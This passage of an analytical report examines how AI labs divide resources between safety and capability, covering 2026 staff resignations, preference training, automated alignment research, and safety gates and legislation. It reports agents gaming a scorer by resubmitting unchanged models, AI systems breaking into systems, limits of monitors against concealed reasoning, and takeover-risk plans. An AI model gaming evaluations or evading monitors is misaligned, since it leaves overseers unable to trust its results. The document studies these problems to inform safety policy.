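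Hiring also affects how much dissent there is. People who think building frontier AI is wrong mostly don't apply to frontier labs, and managers may prefer candidates who share their optimism. Recruits may also lack relevant safety experience. Robinson wrote that in three and a half years at OpenAI he had not, as far as he knew, met a colleague who had worked on making aircraft or nuclear reactors safe.

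Resignations then remove some of the most concerned people who did join. Suppose 30 of a lab's 100 researchers would push hard for more safety work. If 10 of them resign and the lab replaces them with people who wouldn't, their share falls from 30% to 20%. The staff become a little more comfortable with the lab's existing priorities, unless the resignations alarm those who stay or make recruiting harder.

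In October 2026, in the same week that Robinson resigned, OpenAI fired three safety researchers. Mowshowitz wrote that the company had felt forced to fire them, but still counted the firings among the signs that its culture has deep problems. Firing them for their criticism would be strong evidence against OpenAI's buy-in. A lab that takes security seriously has to enforce its confidentiality and security rules, so firing people for breaking them would be little evidence of how OpenAI treats dissent. In either case, colleagues who were thinking of speaking out would probably become more careful.

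### Leaving or staying

Researchers concerned about AI risk disagree about whether they should work at AI companies. One current DeepMind researcher puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high" in a Reuters story that The Jerusalem Post ran as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. He told Palisade that he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight.

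The case for staying is that someone will do the job anyway. If a concerned safety researcher leaves, a less concerned or less able one may take over, and the lab will build the same model with weaker safeguards. This argument is less convincing for capability researchers, because losing one slows the lab down unless the replacement is nearly as good.

The argument for staying also depends on whether the lab could behave differently. Staff often accept that their company can't slow down alone because its rivals wouldn't. Irving told Reuters that the companies exaggerate how much this is purely a coordination problem, and that they could stop unilaterally. If he is right, employees have more reason to demand restraint from their own managers rather than wait for an agreement between companies.

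People who stay have to allow for their own interests too. Mary Phuong of DeepMind encouraged viewers of Palisade's interviews to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her. A well-paid researcher can easily overestimate how much good she does from inside, and her presence may help the company look more careful than it is. But someone who leaves loses access to the models and to the meetings where managers divide the compute. The public attention she gets by resigning may not last, since Robinson was already calling this kind of resignation "something of a cliché" a month after Coxon's.

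Joining a company's board is at least one way for people worried about AI to gain formal power. By November 2026 Christiano was on OpenAI's board, where he could question executives directly. Speaking for himself, he said there was a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or the government would be overthrown. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the idea that a government could fall that soon as an outlier even among people who fear extreme risks. His position gives him more say over OpenAI than signing a letter would, although he still has to persuade the other directors.

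### Did staff pressure move resources?

The order of events in 2026 rules out some claims about influence and leaves others open.

| Date in 2026 | Staff action | Company action |
|---|---|---|
| From April | | Anthropic moves about 150 product engineers to security |
| July | Staff sign *Pacing the Frontier* | OpenAI pauses some research runs after the attack on Hugging Face |
| August | | OpenAI pauses some training and announces wider monitoring |
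| 8 September | Coxon resigns | |
| 12 September | | Amodei calls for a slower pace and Altman agrees; both promise access for outside evaluators |
| By 25 September | | OpenAI pauses much more work after a failure on 20 September |
| October | Robinson resigns | OpenAI fires three safety researchers |
| 30 November | | Anthropic delays training and starts moving more than 100 people to safety work |

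Coxon's resignation can't have caused the August measures at OpenAI, which came weeks earlier. It is more likely to have influenced the calls on 12 September to slow down. That same week Altman told his staff that he was open to slowing the company's development, according to a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr carried in Greek. Since he said this to employees, he was probably responding at least partly to their worries.

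However, both companies had taken similar positions before Coxon left. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic said in June that the world needed a way to slow or pause AI development, and that within a week OpenAI's leaders backed a global body that could do so. The resignation may have made the leaders speak sooner and more plainly than they had planned. That weekend they promised access for evaluators, but neither promise moved compute or engineers to safety.

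The later measures have other plausible causes. OpenAI's September pause came within days of the failure on 20 September. Anthropic acted almost three months after Coxon left, and METR published its findings on the company's accelerating research in between. Staff and executives were also reacting to the same news. If the attack on Hugging Face frightened both groups, it would have led to resignations and reallocations even if neither group had influenced the other.

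Researchers at DeepMind also spoke out, but Google kept releasing frontier models that autumn. OpenAI and Anthropic, which held models back, had both disclosed break-ins by their own systems. This suggests that accidents mattered more than staff opinion, though the comparison is rough because DeepMind, unlike the other two, answers to a large parent company.

But the most effective pressure may never become public. A manager who learns that three key researchers will resign over a training run can postpone it without anyone outside the company hearing about it. Resignations become public mainly when private persuasion has failed, so a list of them could make staff look less influential than they are. Records of which projects researchers refused, and what managers changed in response, would be much better evidence of their influence than the dates of public events.

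## Cheaper safety work and automated safety research

Staff who sign letters or resign are trying to raise safety's share of resources by persuading executives. Researchers can also raise that share by making safety work more useful, or by reducing the compute and engineering time it needs, so that executives would choose it whatever they think of AI's dangers.

### Training on human preferences

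The clearest success of this kind is training models on human preferences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used this method to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which followed instructions. The team hired 40 contractors to write example answers and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the team trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to adjust the fine-tuned GPT-3 so that its answers scored well with the reward model.

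InstructGPT at first did worse than GPT-3 on standard tests of reading comprehension, sentence completion and translation from French, a side effect of alignment training that Ouyang and colleagues called an "alignment tax". The team reduced the losses by mixing ordinary pre-training text into the last stage of training. InstructGPT then beat GPT-3 at sentence completion, but still trailed it on two reading tests and on translation.

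Those losses hardly mattered for the tasks OpenAI's customers gave the model. On customers' prompts, the contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT version with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. The two main training stages for the largest version took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3.

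A manager who cared only about sales would have adopted a method like that. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was more cost-effective than training larger models. They also warned that a technique with a high alignment tax "might not see adoption".

Safety buy-in wasn't necessary for adopting preference training, but it probably mattered more when the method was being developed, and may have been necessary then. Researchers had worked on the method for years, first with simulated robots and Atari games, before it improved anything OpenAI could sell. The company's alignment team did the 2022 work and saw the method as a building block for aligning systems smarter than people.

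The method mainly made the model more obedient. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful. The advantage disappeared without that request, and InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for toxic text. The training made the model more useful to its users but did little to protect people whom those users might want to harm.

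### Safety work with little commercial return

Interpretability and tests for rare deception are harder to justify commercially. Suppose a coding model secretly sabotages one task in a million. A customer who gives it 10,000 tasks has a 99% chance of never seeing the sabotage, so fixing it wins the developer almost no sales. Finding it is also expensive, because a tester would need about 3 million runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

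Some of this work has been put to use anyway. For instance, the small detectors in OpenAI's 2026 monitoring system use a technique from interpretability. But OpenAI extended that system after the attack on Hugging Face, so it probably did so more to avoid another accident than to please customers.

Activation steering is another technique close to interpretability. Researchers find a pattern in a model's internal activity that goes with some behaviour, such as flattery, and strengthen or weaken that pattern. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for ways to fix faults in small models. The agents chose their own techniques, and 24% of their methods used steering.

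Their best method against sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users who are wrong, used steering to produce less sycophantic answers and then trained the model towards them. It closed 26% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 19% in a run that excluded steering and several other techniques. Each figure comes from a single run on a small model, so the result is promising but preliminary.

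### Automated alignment researchers

Chen and colleagues did this work through Anthropic's fellowship programme. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, had already described an agent that reduced sycophancy and similar faults with little human help. The newer study, from August 2026, covered ten failures:

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a correct answer because the user believes something else |
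| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secret steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Under pressure, states something it knows to be false |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source it was given doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes |
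| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits the way someone scores its work and ignores what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, wrote a training method, used it to train a small open model for about half an hour on one chip, and submitted the result to a separate program for scoring. The agents could see and build on each other's results. The rules forbade copying answers from a stronger model or using the test questions, and another copy of Opus 4.8 checked the code for violations before each run.

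Chen and colleagues measured each failure with three to five tests. They scored a method by how much of the gap to a perfect result it closed, so raising a test score from 0.6 to 0.8 would close half the gap. They combined the tests with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closed 90% of the gap on one test and 10% on another would get 30%, and a method that made no progress on one of the tests would get zero.

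Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The methods also helped with all ten failures on a test the agents had never seen, and they kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large. The code is public, so outsiders can repeat these experiments.

But the fixes also seem to have made the models worse at following instructions. Scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, because the study could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Still, if gains and drops were equally likely and the results were independent, all ten would be drops only about once in a thousand tries. InstructGPT was attractive because it followed instructions better, so a lab might hesitate to adopt fixes that weaken that ability.

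The trade-off was clearer when 12 agents spent a week improving a larger model, GLM-4-32B, on ten kinds of failure at once. The best acceptable version scored 21.6 out of 100. Another version scored 48.0, but Chen and colleagues rejected it because it refused more harmless requests than the original model. Of the 73 versions they rejected, 69 had this problem.

The version that scored 48.0 had an average rating of only 1.9 for needless refusals, on a scale from 1 (none) to 10. A lab with strong buy-in might have accepted it. Automated research can make such options easy to find, but someone still has to decide how much helpfulness to give up for safety.

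### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. Participants had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat it.

The comparison is biased in the agents' favour. The humans submitted each idea once and couldn't improve it after seeing results, while the agents' score for each failure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Picking the highest of so many noisy scores also makes the winner look better than it is. Given more time and resources, researchers at frontier labs might have done better than the people in the study.

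In Anthropic's summary, the agents' advantage over humans looks especially large for deception, where the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and the humans closed 20%. But the human figure is an average over six ideas, and Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. The two had the same central idea, which was to train the model to give the same answer under pressure as it would without pressure.

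In a test closer to a lab's real work, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Over about 60 hours, it tried more than 50 solutions. The best one used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. However, Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same audit that produced the score, while the full training also has to cover behaviour outside the ten failures. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

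An earlier study gives reason for caution about relying on such results. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it reached its full ability. The agents scored 0.97 after about 800 hours of combined work, compared with 0.23 for two human researchers over seven days, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). But The Decoder reported that the gains disappeared in production.

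### From hiring to compute

An automated researcher in the August study cost about $4 an hour to run, while Chen and colleagues paid people $150 an hour. At those rates, running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 cost of one human idea that took all eight hours. Training 150 small models for half an hour each would take another 75 hours on a single chip.

The week-long search on GLM-4-32B needed far more hardware. Each of the 12 agents had eight H100s, for a total of about 16,000 chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per H100-hour, the chips would cost about $32,000, four times as much as running the agents. The 96 chips are still less than a ten-thousandth of the capacity that Epoch AI estimated Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

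As agents do more of the research, safety's share of it will depend more on how executives divide compute and less on whom they can hire. Wen and colleagues wrote that alignment had far more exciting research directions than people to work on them. A lab with that shortage can't expand its safety research quickly, even if its leaders want to. With capable agents, the same leaders could double or halve that research within a day by reassigning chips.

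Automated safety research would also make safety researchers easier to replace, which would weaken the pressure staff can put on labs. The convictions of the people who allocate chips would then matter more.

Experiments that need little compute may not be enough for safety research to keep pace with capability research. Capability researchers usually get quick, clear scores, but some alignment failures may appear only after a model has worked for days, and studying them could take many long runs. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will therefore improve more slowly than capability. If so, a lab might need to give safety a larger share of its compute even as many safety experiments come to need less.

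### Spending less or moving faster

Better methods don't guarantee that safety gets more resources. In the one-developer formula, doubling the effectiveness of safety work slightly reduced its share. But if safety work starts out too ineffective to justify any resources, doubling its effectiveness can increase its share. Raising k from 3 to 6, with the other values unchanged, raises safety's share from zero to about 10%. Better methods might therefore increase resources most for neglected work, such as tests for rare deception.

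But automated research would probably make capability work more valuable too. If k and B both double from their starting values, safety's share falls from 11% to 5.5% and the remaining loss stays at 33%, so no one is safer.

A lab could also use better safety methods to move faster at the same risk. Suppose it releases two models a year, each with a 1% chance of causing a serious accident. If a new method halves the risk of each release, the lab can keep its pace and cut the yearly risk from about 2% to 1%. Or it can release four models a year and keep the yearly risk at about 2%, which is the option competition pushes it towards.

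Preference training may already have had a similar effect, since it helped make ChatGPT possible, and ChatGPT then competed with the Superalignment team for OpenAI's chips. Chatbots would probably have become popular without preference training, though perhaps later. Developers could instead train models on collections of existing language tasks with written instructions. Ouyang and colleagues found that versions of GPT-3 trained this way did better than the original, although the contractors preferred InstructGPT to them almost 80% of the time.

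People who work on cheaper safety methods can reply that competing labs will move fast anyway, and that it is better if those labs have good methods. This is convincing if competition sets the pace, but much less so if a lab is waiting for better safeguards before its next big training run, because improving them brings that run forward. Pachocki said that safety constrained OpenAI's development as much as compute did, which suggests that both situations can partly apply to the same company.

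### Failures that customers don't notice

If labs choose safety methods for their commercial return, they will tend to fix the faults that customers complain about, such as invented facts and leaks of private data. Customers don't notice the fault in a model that behaves well until it gets a rare chance to deceive its developers, although that fault could do far more harm.

Automated research has a similar limitation, because agents can only improve what a test measures. When Chen and colleagues gave the agents only one test for prompt injection, the best method closed 71% of the gap on that test. On two related tests, it closed the gap by 2% on one and widened it by 12% on the other. Some failures are too new or too rare to have any test. The study's blog version is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the paper's title more accurately limits the claim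 to "well-characterized" failures.

Automation could make it more worthwhile to build the missing tests. Labs used to get mainly a warning from a test for deception, but agents might now use the test to develop a fix for a few thousand dollars. Chen and colleagues suggest building software that would turn a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test. Leaders who would never give 20% of their compute to long-term alignment might approve a project that small, though someone at the lab would still have to care enough to propose it.

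### Who checks the research

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that a lab's agents could give it convincing but wrong evidence of safety even if none of them meant to mislead it. In capability research, a score usually shows whether a change worked. Alignment researchers can't safely test a powerful model by giving it the chance to cause a catastrophe, so they have to interpret indirect evidence, which people often do badly. If developers train agents to produce research that people approve of, the remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones people miss.

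Evidence from several studies is also hard to combine because their errors may be linked. Suppose each of ten studies has a 30% chance of failing to detect that a model is deceptive. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten would miss the deception would be about six in a million. But if all ten relied on one assumption that had a 10% chance of being false, and would all fail if it were, that chance would be at least 10%. Bowkis and colleagues think hidden links like this are more likely when copies of the same model do the research, because the copies share training and blind spots.

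One reply is to automate only the work that a test can judge, as Chen and colleagues mostly did. Even in that work, they found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance, and none of the cases became a reported result. The monitor could read the agents' written reasoning, which often revealed the cheating, but it might miss a model that was better at hiding its intentions.

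Bowkis and colleagues consider two approaches for work that can't be judged with a test. Developers could train agents on similar tasks that are easier to check and hope the skill carries over, but they couldn't confirm that it had without being able to judge the harder task. Or they could break a hard judgement into smaller ones, for instance by having two AI systems debate a claim until a person only has to settle one point. Some of the smaller judgements would still be hard, and existing methods don't deal well with evidence whose errors are linked.

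Until one of these approaches works, skilled people's time will limit how much automated safety research a lab can trust. If no test could sort the 1,601 methods, an expert who spent an hour on each would need about 40 working weeks. At $150 an hour, that would cost about $240,000, compared with roughly $10,000 to run the agents for the full 48 hours on all ten failures. A lab that gave safety more chips but no more experienced researchers could produce a lot of safety research and have little idea which parts were right.

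## Plans and rules that set how much safety receives

More efficient methods let a lab get more out of its safety budget, but executives still set the size of that budget. Some proposals would fix it as a percentage. Others assume a given level of support for safety staff and plan how to use it. Gates are rules that forbid a lab to train, use or release a model until a stated safety condition is met, so the resources the lab must put into safety depend on how hard the condition is to meet.

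### One third of research budgets

The best-known percentage comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), in which Bengio, Hinton, Yao and 22 colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They described this share as comparable to spending on capability, and cited an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications dealt with safety.

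They argued that more capable models would not automatically be honest, robust or easy to understand, so someone has to fund research aimed directly at those problems. That research takes time, and AI might become dangerous before the work is finished. The figure of a third looks like a judgement about what a serious effort would need rather than a calculation.

No frontier lab appears to have adopted the one-third share. Anthropic estimated that safety received 6% of its AI R&D compute in one week of July 2026. To reach a third, it would have to move 27 of every 100 units of that compute to safety, or add 41 units for safety and leave other research unchanged. Based on the R&D compute spending in its share filing, a third would be about $2 billion every six months, compared with roughly $360 million at 6%. In the one-developer formula, a developer would voluntarily choose a one-third share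 only once buy-in reached about nine times its starting value.

A lab could also reach the target by relabelling existing work. Suppose it spends 6 of every 100 units on research that everyone would call safety, 12 on preference training, 7 on filtering data, 5 on classifiers against misuse and 4 on securing its clusters. Counting all of these as safety would bring it to 34% without reallocating anything. Dean and Larsen's stricter rule would count the preference training and filtering as capability, leaving at most 15% for safety. The words "ethical use" in the original call widen the category further.

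The proposal is a call to companies and funders, so it has no auditor and no penalty. A law could supply both, but it would control only what a lab spends, not what it achieves. In Gan's model of racing labs, raising the safety share to 25% left the chance of catastrophe above 50%. But a fixed share would protect research that no lab needs for its next model, which commercial pressure reduces most.

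### Planning for the support available

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) of Redwood Research asks what people should do at each level of political will. He describes five situations, despite the title. Several end in a "handoff", when people entrust further safety work to AI systems.

| Plan | Support it assumes | Time it frees for safety | What happens with it |
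|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | 10 years | Extensive safety investment and a slow, controlled rise in capability |
| B | The US government secures a lead | 1–3 years | A focused safety effort |
| C | The leading company is willing to spend its lead | 2–9 months | Work on misalignment, then a quick and possibly rough handoff |
| D | Very little support inside the company | No set period | A small team uses limited compute to reduce risk and prepare a handoff |
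| E | Almost none | None | People concentrate on building political will |

Greenblatt's estimates of the risk of AI takeover range from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. These are one researcher's judgements, and they don't isolate the effect of safety's share of resources, because the plans differ even more in how much time they allow. He thinks people should focus most of their effort on improving Plans C and D, where a company's leaders and staff matter most.

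The events of 2023–2026 mostly fall in that range. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks is slightly less than the two months at the low end of Plan C. OpenAI's Superalignment team, with about 25 people and perhaps 1–2% of the compute, was closer to Plan D.

*Ten people on the inside* (Shlegeris, 2025) describes a situation like Plan D in more detail. Ten employees who are very worried about misalignment work at a company that isn't. They have about 3% of its compute and can do roughly what they like, as long as putting up with them is easier than firing them. The company will remove any safety measure that makes a colleague's work harder, so the ten need techniques that add complexity only for their own team.

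Readers argued about the 3%. One, who had persuaded Shlegeris to raise the number, said ten people among 1,000 researchers would get 1% of compute by headcount, but thought they could get more for obviously reasonable projects, such as monitoring how staff use the models. Another cut the same 1% to 0.3%, because a company unconcerned about safety would value their work less than other research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $16 billion on compute in 2025. Three percent of that is $480 million, or $48 million for each of the ten, while 0.3% is $4.8 million each. The lower figure seems more believable for a company that doesn't care about safety.

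The second reader thought the ten could do useful work even with 0.3%. The bigger obstacle was other engineers' time, since almost everything useful affects everyone else's work. A monitor that afterwards reads records of what models did, without delaying anything, might come close to leaving that work unaffected. If so, methods that need few resources and add little monitoring overhead are worth more in this situation than a larger budget.

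### Gates proposed in 2026

These plans are not binding and need no inspector, but a gate requires someone to decide whether a lab may go ahead. The main versions from the autumn of 2026 differ greatly on who decides.

| Gate | Who checks | What happens on failure | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety cases for RL training | Senior leaders, with access for an internal oversight committee and auditors | Any one of the reviewing leaders can veto the run | As company policy, which OpenAI can change |
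| Pachocki's capability thresholds | Undecided | Labs would stop at the limit until they reached a safety milestone | No, it is a proposal |
| Amodei's five principles | Government agencies or licensed testers, plus evaluators inside the labs | Authorities could block training or use | Only if Congress enacts them |
| White House Accord | An external auditor and a board committee | No legal penalty | No |

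### OpenAI's safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from industries where accidents can kill people. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) applies it earlier, during training. The company believes labs should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier RL run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

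The documents cover how the team trained the model to behave, contains it, and monitors it. In the review 卜 describes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from another team first looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent, which the training team has to answer. The case then goes to the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can stop the run. The executive in charge of the run answers for the safety case in performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a priority alarm in time, the run pauses automatically.

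Nearly every step takes engineers' time. Staff have to look for faulty training tasks, attack the sandboxes, keep records that no one can alter, and write and answer the dissent. The guidelines cover only RL training, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. But OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that it was using safety cases and also required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use or from internal use to customers. It acknowledged that these requirements slow its releases.

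Everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would also give vetoes to the board and to members of the technical staff, so that one level of management doesn't hold them all. He doubts that even the full list would be a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, but he thinks it is far better than what labs did before. Shlegeris had suggested that this level of caution should mean less than a 1% chance that a developer's AIs escape in their first year of deployment, but he expected competition to keep most developers from meeting that standard.

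### Pachocki's capability thresholds

On 22 November Pachocki proposed that all frontier developers agree on limits that they would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models better. He wanted to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI publishes its logarithm:

L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

N is the number of tokens in a test text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower L means better predictions, and exp(−L) is the typical probability the model gives to the right token. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports the values of L below, and the last column converts them, assuming natural logarithms.

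| Stage | L | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, fluent conversation | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4, useful step-by-step reasoning | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity | below 0.8 | above 45% |
| Pachocki expects further abilities but can't say which | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

Pachocki wrote that nobody at OpenAI had predicted which abilities would appear at which score, which is part of his case for stopping at agreed points. He suggested that the milestone for passing the first limit could be a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. This would be an unusually direct way to fund safety work, because a lab could not meet the condition with documents or extra guards and would have to pay for research until someone produced a better way to monitor models.

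Pachocki's proposal leaves most of the details unspecified. He named no first limit or starting date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that he did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. A week later, OpenAI's leaders said that the test for passing the first threshold should be how well people can monitor the model, but they did not name a verifier either.

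Perplexity is also a poor lock on its own. OpenAI measured it on a fixed sample of its own internal code, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), so the scores can't be compared directly with those of labs that use other data. A neutral body could test every lab's models on the same secret text, but the labs would have to give it access to unreleased models.

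The measure also doesn't capture gains a model makes after pre-training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart and GPT-5.2 could do far more. A limit just beyond GPT-4's score might have allowed all of that progress. Pachocki accepts that labs would need to combine perplexity with other measurements.

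### Amodei's principles, the Accord and audit laws

Amodei's outline for federal legislation, published on 30 November, has five parts. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) summarises them:

- Companies would assess the risks of training models and using them internally, as well as the risks of releasing them.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, reports that audits could block deployment.
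- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access like that of employees.
- A new, more capable model could not help to improve future models for 60 to 90 days.
- Authorities could block training or use if a model's abilities passed set limits without matching progress in safeguards.

The last part comes closest to setting how much safety receives, because a lab could advance only as fast as its safeguards did. The waiting period has a less obvious effect, and Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic's own 14-day version exempts safety work.

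Suppose the law had the same exemption, and the newest model made its users twice as productive as the previous one. A lab that gave 6% of its effort to safety would get about 11% of its output from safety work during the wait, without changing its budget. The real effect would depend on how much the newest model helps each kind of research. Regulators could also extend the wait. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026) quotes Amodei comparing this to the control rod in a reactor.

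Labs are already under a weaker agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed on 29 September. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* says the accord relies on self-regulation and that Trump called it "morally binding". According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

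The Accord may still have shifted some effort toward safety. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI presented its agreements with four outside assessors as a way of meeting the Accord. Amodei welcomed the Accord but warned that the public could be at risk if even one company goes back on its voluntary commitments.

Unlike the Accord, audit laws such as the one in Illinois make outside checks a legal duty, but they do not necessarily let an auditor block a lab's work. If an auditor can only report a fault, the company can weigh embarrassment or a fine against the cost of fixing it. Auditors have far more influence over where a lab sends its engineers when the lab needs their approval before it can train its next model.

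### How a gate moves resources without changing values

In a hypothetical example, a lab needs 20 weeks to prepare its next model, and each week of delay after that costs it $50 million in lost sales. A gate requires a safety case that takes 600 person-weeks. Twenty people would finish it in 30 weeks, delaying the model by 10 weeks at a cost of $500 million, while 30 people would finish it in 20 weeks and cause no delay. Even an executive with no concern for safety would move ten more people to the safety case, because together they would prevent $500 million in lost sales, or $50 million each.

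Without the gate, moving the same ten people to safety work would not bring any sales forward, so that executive would leave them in capability work. The gate changes what safety work earns without changing the executive's values. Something similar happened at OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that meeting the company's own stricter conditions for training took substantial engineering work and delayed frontier research.

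In the example, the lab would gain nothing by adding a 31st person, so it stops spending once safety no longer delays the model. Under a gate, a lab therefore does only as much safety work as the condition requires. The lab spends little if safety turns out to be easy, but if it turns out to be very hard, the lab might have to spend far more than a third of its budget, which a fixed share would never require.

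Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A permanent ban like this might prevent more danger than any gate, but it would give companies no commercial reason to fund safety research on the banned systems, because no amount of research would let companies build them.

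The same arithmetic gives the lab a reason to weaken the gate. If the executive could persuade the reviewers to accept a safety case half as long, 20 people would finish it in 15 weeks and the lab would not have to move anyone.

### Meeting the rules on paper

One objection to such rules is that they achieve little in a company that isn't committed to safety. David Robinson, who blamed OpenAI's culture when he resigned, doesn't think new rules and laws will be enough, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could write requirements for a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game.

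He points out that Anthropic already has one framework for California's transparency law and another that it actually works by. OpenAI has a similar pair. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how the company's practices fit Californian and European requirements, while its Preparedness Framework remains the basis for its decisions and includes practices that go beyond the law. A company may sensibly promise regulators less than it hopes to do, so a second document isn't evidence of bad faith. But if a lab already exceeds the legal minimum, the law mostly adds paperwork and moves few resources to safety.

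One answer is to check what a lab does instead of what it writes. An evaluator inside the company can see whether a monitor stops a run, which OpenAI's monitor failed to do in September. Rules may also help build the culture Robinson wants, since the nuclear plants he holds up as a model operate under authorities that can shut them down. Someone still has to care enough to notice dangers the rules left out, so a gate can replace only part of a lab's buy-in.

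### Who gains from a gate

Leading firms can afford compliance more easily than newcomers. A safety case that cost $20 million would be about 0.1% of what OpenAI spent on compute in 2025, but a fifth of a start-up's $100 million budget. Brivael Le Pogam, the start-up founder who accused Anthropic of shutting out newcomers, also complained that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials who could switch it off.

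A gate that applies only above a high level of capability would spare most start-ups, and a company that can train a frontier model can usually pay for a safety case too. Such a gate doesn't clearly favour the leading lab either, because that lab reaches each threshold first and rivals can catch up while it waits. The firms' interests also partly overlap with the public's. OpenAI wants shared standards so that caution doesn't put a lab at a competitive disadvantage, which is the same problem that drives the race to the bottom.

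The concern about who writes the rules is harder to dismiss. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. They would know the technology best, but they would also be setting rules for their own next models. Giving a public agency the final decision would reduce that conflict of interest, though it would not answer Le Pogam's objection to powerful officials.

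### Whether liability is enough

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, thinks existing liability law is sufficient. The view has some economic logic, because a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it and can choose the cheapest effective precautions without waiting for a regulator to list them. Nvidia sells chips to the labs, so it would lose business if safety gates slowed them down.

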